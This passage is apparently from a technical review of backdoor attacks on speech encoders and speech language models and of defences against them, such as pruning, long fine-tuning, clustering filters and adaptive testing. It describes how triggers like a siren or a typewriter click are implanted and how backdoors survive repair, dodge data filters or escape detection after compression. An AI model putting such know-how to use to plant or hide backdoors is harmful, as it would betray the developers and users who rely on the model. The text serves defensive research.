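The answer is about the same whatever the person said. No choice of *H* can fix this, because *v* contains no information about the speech. Even a developer who guessed the trigger and trained *H* on correctly labelled recordings with sirens would fail if the encoder stayed frozen. (The exception is a network that also reads the encoder's earliest layers, before the one the attacker altered.)

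The siren backdoor in HuBERT affected all nine tasks that Yun and colleagues tried. The table shows five of them.

| Task and measure | Ordinary speech, untampered → altered encoder | Speech with siren, untampered → altered encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 11.4% → 11.4% | 14.4% → 98.4% |
| Spoken commands, accuracy | 95.7% → 94.3% | 93.3% → 28.0% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 81.9% → 76.9% | 79.1% → 0.7% |
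| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 5.8% → 5.5% | 6.1% → 31.3% |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 62.0% → 61.3% | 61.2% → 34.7% |

The only noticeable sign of tampering on ordinary speech is the five-point loss in speaker identification. A developer would need results from an untampered encoder to spot it.

The easiest protection against this attack is to download the encoder from its original publisher, since the attacker has to republish an altered copy. That doesn't help if someone poisoned the publisher's own training data.

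### Pruning HuBERT and deleting frames

Yun and colleagues tested three defences on transcription, using the smallest version of HuBERT (about 95 million weights). One was fine-pruning, and another deleted a share of the frames in each recording before the model processed it. The table gives word error rates.

| Share of neurons or frames removed | Pruning, ordinary speech | Pruning, speech with siren | Deleting frames, ordinary speech | Deleting frames, speech with siren |
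|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% | 11.4% | 98.1% |
| 10% | not tested | not tested | 12.9% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 17.8% | 98.6% |
| 30% | not tested | not tested | 39.7% | 99.1% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% | 83.2% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% | not tested | not tested |

Pruning 20% of the neurons raised the error rate on ordinary speech by 2.5 points and barely affected the backdoor. Pruning 60% made the backdoor much weaker but doubled the error rate.

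The pruning itself and the noise of the siren each cause some of the remaining 37.3% error. With an untampered encoder, the siren adds 3 points of error. After 60% pruning, it still adds 13.9 points, so what is left of the backdoor probably causes roughly 11 of them.

Yun and colleagues describe pruning as removing the neurons most sensitive to the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger. A real defender might not know it, and so might do worse than this.

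Deleting frames only made the results worse. A siren lasts for many frames and sounds much the same in all of them, so a recording that loses 40% of its frames still contains plenty of siren. Speech is less repetitive, so losing a few frames can remove the consonant that distinguishes one word from another.

Yun and colleagues also considered defences made for image and text encoders but found them unsuitable, because they were designed for an attacker who wants the model to output one particular class. The attacker here doesn't know what task the developer will train the encoder for, so they have no target class.

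### The cost of fine-tuning the whole model

The defence that worked was much longer fine-tuning of all the weights, including the encoder's. The usual recipe for transcription makes 25,000 updates to the weights, using 10 hours of labelled speech, and it left the backdoor intact. For the defence, Yun and colleagues made 80,000 updates and used four batches of recordings for each update instead of one. Training therefore took about

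(80,000 ÷ 25,000) × 4 = 3.2 × 4 = 12.8

times as long. A job that normally takes a day would take almost 13.

The defence also needs enough labelled speech. Yun and colleagues varied the amount from 10 to 100 hours, and the error rate on triggered speech fell below 20% only with 80 hours or more. The factor of 12.8 in computation doesn't depend on the amount of speech, because the number of updates stays the same. A developer with only 10 hours could therefore do all the extra computation and still have a working backdoor.

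An error rate just under 20% doesn't show that the backdoor is completely gone. The untampered model's 14.4% error rate on speech with a siren comes from the short recipe with 10 hours of speech. An untampered model with the longer training would probably make fewer errors, which would make the gap larger.

The attacker can also raise the amount of data the defender needs. When Yun and colleagues implanted the backdoor with about 200 hours of speech instead of about 100, it partly survived fine-tuning on up to 60 hours. Fine-tuning on more than that still weakened it.

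Ordinary fine-tuning can be enough against a backdoor that comes from a different kind of training, as it was for the voice-activated backdoor in Whisper. Krčo and colleagues conclude that this backdoor mainly threatens Whisper models used exactly as downloaded. A developer who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning will be enough.

### Why this repair suits transcription and few other tasks

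Long fine-tuning needs many hours of labelled speech, and Yun and colleagues say that only transcription has enough of it. Audiobooks, for instance, come with their text, but labels for emotion or intent usually require someone to listen and judge, or actors to perform. Developers of systems for these tasks also tend to keep the encoder frozen, partly because fine-tuning its many weights on a small dataset can make the model memorise the examples.

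A developer could try to clean the encoder by fine-tuning it on transcription and then reuse it for another task. Yun and colleagues call the defence task-specific and didn't test such reuse. It seems a poor choice for speaker verification in particular, since training on transcription rewards an encoder for ignoring differences between voices. Starting again with an encoder from a more trustworthy source would probably be better.

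Even for transcription, the defence removes much of the reason for using a pretrained encoder, which is to save labelled data and computing.

### Which part of a speech language model to replace first

A speech language model adds two parts to the encoder, and an attacker could poison either one. A connector converts the encoder's output into the form the language model expects, and the language model writes the answer. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested the parts separately. They used WavLM as the encoder, a small convolutional network as the connector and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, as the language model. They fine-tuned TinyLlama by training adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left its original weights unchanged.

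The trigger was a typewriter click. In one attack, it made the model replace the transcript with a fixed sentence, and in another it made the model label the speaker "angry". After training the whole system on poisoned data, the team kept one poisoned part frozen and trained the other two on clean data. The figures below are from the 2026 revision of the study, *Where Do Backdoors Live?*

| Poisoned part, kept frozen | Parts trained on clean data | Attack success, transcription | Attack success, emotion |
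|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Connector and adapters | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector | Encoder and adapters | 0% | 19.1% |
| Adapters | Encoder and connector | 0% | 17.2% |

The original 2025 version gives 99.85% for the poisoned encoder on the emotion task, so the exact rate is uncertain. The figures for the other two parts are the same in both versions.

A developer should therefore replace the encoder first. In the emotion test, even an untampered model mislabels about 14% of recordings as "angry". With a clean encoder but a poisoned connector or poisoned adapters, the rate was only 3 to 5 points higher, so little of the backdoor was left.

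Fortier and colleagues also trained one part at a time on poisoned data, with the other two clean and frozen. The encoder alone learned both backdoors, with success rates of 95.88% for transcription and 100% for emotion. The connector alone reached 59.00% and 95.88%, and the adapters alone reached 0% and 49.56%.

Replacing the encoder doesn't protect a developer whose own data is poisoned. Training the connector and adapters on poisoned data produced backdoors even when the encoder was clean and frozen. These backdoors worked 90.95% of the time for transcription and 93.09% for emotion. A developer in this position needs both a trusted encoder and filtered data.

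A poisoned encoder can still harm transcription, despite the measured attack success rate of zero. An attack counted as successful only if the model produced the attacker's exact sentence, so a garbled transcript would have counted as a failed attack. The siren attack on HuBERT is designed only to ruin the transcript, and it survives ordinary training on clean data.

### Fine-tuning the encoder instead of replacing it

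In the 2025 version, Fortier and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could repair the poisoned encoder. They fine-tuned either the last 15 of WavLM's 24 layers or all of them. The clean data came from CREMA-D, the set of acted emotions on which they had trained the model, or from IEMOCAP, another collection of emotional speech. The table gives results on CREMA-D, where the backdoor worked 99.85% of the time before fine-tuning.

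| Clean data | Layers fine-tuned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Last 15 | 95.44% | 69.02% |
| CREMA-D | All 24 | 19.12% | 69.15% |
| IEMOCAP | Last 15 | 16.13% | 21.10% |
| IEMOCAP | All 24 | 20.57% | 22.68% |

Fine-tuning all the layers on CREMA-D looks like the best repair, but the result may be unreliable. The two figures for this method match those for the frozen, poisoned connector to two decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error. It is also odd that fine-tuning the last 15 layers achieved so little, because those were the only encoder layers the poisoned training had changed.

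After fine-tuning on IEMOCAP, the model was barely better than guessing among CREMA-D's six emotions, so its low attack success rates there are little evidence that the backdoor was weakened. The results on IEMOCAP itself are more encouraging, with attack success at 11% to 14%, about the rate at which an untampered model mistakenly predicts "angry". Accuracy was 44.73% with 15 layers fine-tuned and 56.54% with all 24, compared with 49.47% for a model trained only on IEMOCAP. Fine-tuning an encoder on a new dataset may therefore weaken its backdoor, but this suits only developers who no longer need the old task.

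### Poison hidden behind larger differences

The same study shows why a filter may miss poisoned recordings when a model does several tasks at once. The model's representations (embeddings) have to carry information about the words as well as the speaker's gender, age and emotion, so the trigger is only one of many reasons two recordings may be represented differently.

Fortier and colleagues tried activation clustering, which splits the examples under each label into two groups and checks whether one of them is poisoned. It failed on the transcription, emotion, gender and age tasks because the recordings grouped by the speaker's gender. The poison did separate when the team used four groups, but they found that number by trial and error.

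Suppose 1,000 recordings are correctly labelled "angry", half from women and half from men, and an attacker adds 100 poisoned ones, also half and half. Splitting them into two groups separates the women from the men, so each group has 550 recordings, 50 of them poisoned. In activation clustering, equal group sizes are a sign of clean data. A defender who discarded one group anyway would lose half the genuine recordings and leave half the poisoned ones. Splitting into four might give two groups of 500 and two of 50, with the poisoned recordings in the small groups.

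A real defender doesn't know that four is the right number of groups. They could try several numbers, but as the number grows, the algorithm also produces small groups of harmless recordings, such as those from one noisy microphone. Someone would have to listen to a sample from each small group to tell which are harmless. The defender could also split the recordings by gender first and search within each half, but the next largest difference might then be age or recording quality instead of the trigger.

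The filter by Thebaud and colleagues partly avoids this problem for tasks with few labels, such as emotion recognition. It uses 1,000 clusters, so separating men's and women's voices does no harm as long as each cluster's most common label is correct.

### Defences for audio language models

Few defences exist for larger audio language models, which hold conversations and answer questions about audio. Wang and colleagues describe backdoor defences for audio in general as "still in their infancy".

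Filtering the input is one option. The Silero voice-activity detector stopped nearly all the noise triggers in *Hidden in the Noise* but was much less effective against triggers in the speech itself. The table gives attack success rates before and after filtering.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% → 55.0% | 100% → 95.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Emotion | 100% → 35.0% | 100% → 97.9% | 100% → 96.0% |
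| Accent | 34.3% → 15.0% | 40.7% → 42.2% | 78.2% → 68.0% |

The detector helped Qwen2-Audio more than the other two models, but the experiment doesn't show why. *Hidden in the Noise* concludes that defending these models effectively remains an open problem.

A different defence applies when the model is trustworthy but an add-on may not be. *TrojanWave* (Hanif, Agro and colleagues, 2025) studies models that classify a sound by comparing its representation with that of a text description of each class. Developers can adapt such a model without changing its weights by learning a prompt, a small set of numbers that adjusts the text representations. They can also download a prompt that someone else has trained, which can contain a backdoor.

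To clean a suspect prompt *p′*, Hanif and colleagues train a new prompt *p* on a few clean examples. Training starts from *p′* and minimises

(average loss on the clean examples with prompt *p*) − *λ* × (distance between *p* and *p′*)

The first term keeps the prompt accurate, and the second lowers the score as the prompt moves away from the suspect one, *p′*. Suppose that *λ* is 0.1 and two candidate prompts both have a loss of 0.30 on clean examples. The prompt at a distance of 0.2 from *p′* scores 0.28, and the one at a distance of 1.5 scores 0.15. Training minimises the score, so it favours the more distant prompt, which classifies clean sounds equally well but is less likely to have kept the backdoor.

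Hanif and colleagues report that this neutralises the backdoor without harming performance on clean sounds. Their 11 datasets cover music, everyday noises and emotional speech. Setting *λ* requires care because the distance has no upper limit, so a large *λ* could keep pushing the prompt away even after it has become inaccurate. The method also needs clean, labelled examples, which a developer could instead use to train a new prompt from scratch.

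Research on models that take images has gone further. In *PurMM*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) remove backdoor effects from the visual embeddings that a language model receives, at run time and without retraining. They report much lower attack success and normal performance on clean inputs. A similar method might work in audio when the trigger is a short click, because its effect may be confined to a few embeddings. It would be harder to use when the trigger is an emotional voice, which affects the whole recording, because removing the affected embeddings would also remove the words.

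## Testing whether a defence worked and was worth its cost

A developer who has filtered the data or repaired the model usually can't check whether a backdoor remains, because they don't know the trigger. They can instead train one copy of the model on data poisoned with known triggers and an otherwise identical copy on clean data, then apply the defence to both with the same settings. This measures how well the defence handles those triggers, but it can't prove that the real model is clean.

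The developer should first decide how much clean accuracy they are willing to lose. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a study of image models, allows a loss of two percentage points. If a model starts at 95%, the defence has to stop once accuracy falls below 93%, and it is judged by the lowest attack success rate it can reach within that limit. According to the study, no other known paper on backdoor defences stated such a limit.

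The tests then follow in this order:

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Play the same trigger to the clean copy | Blaming the backdoor for mistakes that the noise causes in any model |
| 2. Score triggered recordings against their true labels | Counting a wrong answer as a success because it isn't the attacker's |
| 3. Compare the scores with chance | Mistaking a broken model for a repaired one |
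| 4. Vary the trigger's type and loudness and the poisoning rate | Generalising from one easy attack |
| 5. Apply the defence to the clean copy | Overlooking the harm to models that nobody poisoned |
| 6. Play the trigger through a loudspeaker | Trusting digital results that change in a real room |
| 7. Repeat the tests after compressing the model | Approving a different model from the one people will use |
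| 8. Let an attacker adapt to the defence | Assuming that attackers won't respond |

Each test needs several training runs. When Abad and colleagues ran image defences ten times each, clean accuracy was stable for most of them, but attack success varied widely for more than half.

### Controls, true labels and chance

Without an untampered model as a control, errors caused by noise can be mistaken for a working backdoor. Yun and colleagues built a model whose backdoor was triggered by a beep followed by a bark. A bark alone raised its word error rate from 11.4% to 14.9%, which could look like partial activation, but the same bark raised an untampered model's rate to 18.6%.

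The control also has to use the same equipment as the test of the backdoored model. A siren raised the untampered model's error rate by about 2.6 points when the researchers mixed it in digitally, and by 9.8 points when they played it through a loudspeaker. Comparing the backdoored model's loudspeaker result with the digital control would overstate the backdoor's effect by about 11 points.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for image models, uses the term robust accuracy for the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Ideally, a defence raises robust accuracy by as much as it lowers attack success. If robust accuracy rises by less, the difference is the share of triggered inputs that now get a different wrong answer.

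*BackdoorBench* also combines attack success and clean accuracy in one score, the defence effectiveness rate:

(drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1)/2

Any negative drop counts as zero, so doing nothing scores 0.50. The EAT model that fine-pruning reduced to guessing among ten words scores (0.995 − 0.855 + 1)/2 = 0.57. A useless model can therefore score higher than an undefended one, so accuracy needs a separate comparison with chance.

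Attack success should be compared with how often the model would give the attacker's word through ordinary error, rather than with chance. After gradient-norm fine-tuning, the ten-word ResNet still gave the attacker's word for 9.73% of triggered recordings on average, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But the model recognised about 90% of ordinary commands, so it wasn't guessing. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong words, each would come up only about 1% of the time. Some of the backdoor therefore probably survived.

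### Varying the attack

A tester should first check that the attack works without a defence. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, a correct-label attack called Narcissus succeeded less than 0.2% of the time on undefended models trained on MNIST, so any defence would have seemed to stop it.

Loudness can have a similar effect. Yun and colleagues used a siren at different volumes to implant backdoors, then varied the volume again in testing. The table gives word error rates. A higher decibel value means a quieter siren relative to the speech.

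| Siren in the test | Untampered model | Backdoor trained at 10 decibels | Backdoor trained at 20 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decibels | 14.4% | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| 15 decibels | 12.9% | 93.1% | 97.0% |
| 20 decibels | 12.3% | 53.7% | 93.4% |
| No siren | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.5% |

The backdoor trained with the louder siren lost almost half its effect when the siren was quiet. If a tester used the loud siren before applying a defence and the quiet one afterwards, a useless defence would appear to work. But an attacker can also train the backdoor to respond to a quiet siren.

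How much the type of trigger matters depends on the task. In transcription, a siren, a flute, an oboe and a bark all raised the error rate to at least 96%. In speaker verification, the siren raised the equal error rate to 31.3%, but the bark raised it to only 15.6%.

A defence's protection and its effect on accuracy can both change with the poisoning rate, so a test at a single rate can miss a large loss of accuracy. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, anti-backdoor learning left models with an average accuracy of 79.9% with no poisoned data, 53.1% with 5% of the data poisoned, and 17.9% with 20% poisoned.

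### Measuring the cost against a clean copy

Researchers usually measure the accuracy lost to a defence by comparing the poisoned model's accuracy before and after the defence. This can mislead if the poisoned model was unusually good or bad to begin with.

*TARE* (2026) checked this on CIFAR-10 by training unpoisoned versions of the models used to test each attack. For five attacks, these versions had an accuracy of 93.7% to 93.9%. For two others, they reached only about 91.5%, because their training didn't reduce its step size towards the end. A defence that trains such a model further can recover this missing accuracy, and so appear to reduce accuracy less than it does. According to *TARE*, this also biases the defence effectiveness ratings in *BackdoorBench*.

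The speech results may have the opposite problem. In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, four of the five backdoored ResNets trained to recognise ten words had a clean accuracy of 92% to 94% before the repair. The fifth, whose triggers were everyday sounds, fell from 99.91% to 89.15% after the repair. That drop accounts for just over half of the average loss across the five models. Without an untampered model for comparison, we can't tell how much of it is real damage from the repair.

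### Loudspeakers and live speech

Most experiments add the trigger to a digital file. In a real attack, the sound has to travel through a room and a microphone, which can weaken the trigger. Playing the audio through loudspeakers lowered the word error rate caused by Yun and colleagues' siren backdoor from 99.9% to about 81%. The rate was 82.7% when the speech and the siren came from separate loudspeakers on opposite sides of the microphone, which is closer to a real attack.

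How much a trigger's success rate drops when it is played aloud depends on the task as well as the trigger. Wang and colleagues played a fixed tone and a room echo in a meeting room and found that both triggers still worked every time in speaker identification. In spoken command recognition, their success rates fell to 90% and 93.3%, respectively.

*FlowMur* (2023) went further by testing its attack on live speech. Six people sat in front of a laptop and said each command ten times normally and ten times while a phone one metre away played the trigger. The attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for every speaker, and clean accuracy stayed above 90%.

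A tester should also play ordinary speech through the same equipment. In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, playback alone raised the untampered model's error rate from 11.2% to 15.3%. A defence that works well on clean digital files might do more damage, or raise more false alarms, on replayed recordings.

### After compression

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs faster and fits on a phone. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely, for instance with 8 bits instead of 32. Eight bits allow 256 values. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, those values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.3472 is stored as 0.35.

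Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether five defences could still recognise a backdoored image model after compression. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on traffic signs, with a small white square as the trigger. They ran each defence on both models, giving ten tests at each level of precision.

| Precision | Backdoors detected | Attack success, CIFAR-10 / signs | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 / signs |
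|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2 of 10 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 8 bits | 0 of 10 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 4 bits | 1 of 10 | 91.0% / 99.3% | 52.7% / 95.6% |

Compression to 8 bits left the backdoors fully working but reduced detections to zero. But all the detections before compression came from Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that the model will choose after an unusually small change to the input. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, STRIP and a check based on fine-pruning failed even before compression, at the settings their inventors recommended. The fine-pruning check only counted inactive neurons and didn't remove any, so the experiment can't show whether compression undoes a repair.

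Neural Cleanse may also have failed because of a technical fault. On the uncompressed CIFAR-10 model, the tool needed a change of size 215.6 to reach the attacker's class, against a median of 282.1 for all classes. After 8-bit compression, the size was 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding the weights left the tool's search without useful gradients. If so, the tool had stopped working, and a version adapted to compressed models might still find the backdoor. The compression function they used also normally leaves convolutional layers uncompressed, so most of the network may have stayed at full precision.

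It is still sensible for developers to follow Pandey and Ye's advice to run the defence on the full-precision model, compress the model, and then measure clean accuracy and attack success again. The second measurement matters because, as Pandey and Ye note, other researchers have built backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model.

### An attacker who knows the defence

In the last test, the tester keeps the defence and its settings fixed and gives the attacker a full description of them. The attacker may then change the trigger, the poisoned examples or, if they control it, the training process. The tester reports the best attack found and the concessions it required, such as a louder trigger or more poisoned examples.

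An adaptive attack can overturn a good result, as happened with voice anonymisation when the attacker trained on anonymised recordings. A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the people who test a defence are often its inventors and may not try very hard to break it.

### What 183 papers tested

The November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues shows how often researchers skip these steps in published work. It covers 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025.

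About 58% of the defences considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), which leaves more than two in five with no adaptive test. The review's introduction says that such tests almost never happen, which doesn't fit its own count.

The other attackers were mostly weak. Most attacks changed labels and used visible triggers, and the five most common all dated from 2021 or earlier. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

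The defences' side effects and running times received even less attention. Papers reported clean accuracy for only about 48% of defences at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences, and about 5% of all the papers gave running times. Most didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues also reran 15 defences (16 according to their abstract) against five attacks, using four types of network and three image datasets. The table shows average accuracy with some of these defences when there was no attack. The averages are only roughly comparable because some runs failed.

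| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| Neural attention distillation | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 20.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% |

Guessing among 1,000 classes would give an accuracy of 0.1%. With anti-backdoor learning, accuracy on ImageNet-1K fell to 0.2% once 0.5% of the data was poisoned, although the defence looks harmless here. Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that combined very low attack success with good accuracy on ImageNet-1K, but it ruined the CIFAR-100 models. A defence's results on one dataset therefore did not reliably predict its results on another.

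The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing. Three defences did not finish within ten hours in some tests, and some runs on ImageNet-1K failed after using over 300 gigabytes of memory. All the defences ran with their default settings, so tuning might have improved the results.

Most papers in the review study images, although text became more common from 2022. The reruns used only images. The numbers therefore don't apply directly to speech. But Speech Commands, with its one-second clips and short word list, resembles the small image datasets, so success on it is weak evidence about transcription.

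### When a defence pays for itself

Even an effective defence may cost more than it saves. A simple rule is that it pays if

*p* × *q* × (drop in attack success) × (loss per attack) > (drop in clean accuracy) × (loss per ordinary error)

Here, *p* is the chance that the model has a backdoor, and *q* is the share of recordings that contain the trigger if there is a backdoor. The left side is the expected saving per recording, and the right side is the expected cost. For run-time screening, the right side would be the false-alarm rate times the cost of a false alarm.

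Nobody knows *p* or *q* for real speech systems. Purely as an illustration, suppose that *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.001, so that a defender should expect ten attacks per million recordings. The average results for the ten-word ResNet then give:

| | Gradient-norm fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in attack success (percentage points) | 81.99 | 66.68 |
| Drop in clean accuracy (percentage points) | 4.14 | 62.92 |
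| Attacks prevented per million recordings | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Extra ordinary errors per million recordings | 41,400 | 629,200 |
| Extra errors per attack prevented | about 5,000 | about 94,000 |

An attack would have to do as much harm as about 5,000 ordinary errors to justify gradient-norm fine-tuning, and about 94,000 to justify fine-pruning. If a misheard command wastes a penny's worth of someone's time, those break-even points are losses of about £50 and £940 per attack. Gradient-norm fine-tuning might be worthwhile for a model that controls a door lock, but not for one that controls a lamp. Fine-pruning wouldn't be worthwhile for either, because people would stop using a model that gets two thirds of their commands wrong.

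The answer depends heavily on *p*. If the developer catches a triggered recording and becomes certain that the model has a backdoor, *p* rises to 1 and the thresholds fall to about 50 and 940 errors. Leaving out the ResNet with the suspicious 99.91% accuracy also lowers the first threshold, from about 5,000 errors to about 3,100.

This calculation also uses accuracy losses measured on backdoored models, although with *p* at 0.01 the developer is 99% likely to be applying the defence to a clean one. The right side should mostly use the loss measured on a clean copy, which these experiments didn't include.

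The rule also leaves out computing, staff time, delay and the collection of clean data. Suppose the repair takes £2,000 of staff time and the model then handles a million recordings. The 41,400 extra errors cost £414, so preventing 8.2 attacks costs £2,414 in total, and the break-even loss per attack rises from about £50 to about £290. With 10% of the clean training data instead of 5%, gradient-norm fine-tuning caused no average loss of accuracy on the three backdoors tested. Under the rule, it would then be worth using against any harmful attack, however small the harm, because the work of finding and checking another thousand or so clips isn't counted.

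An average loss per attack can also be misleading, because an attacker who can open a safe may use the trigger only once, when it is worth most. For commands like opening a safe, asking for a second form of confirmation may be cheaper than repairing the model, and it doesn't affect anyone who only wants to turn on a light.
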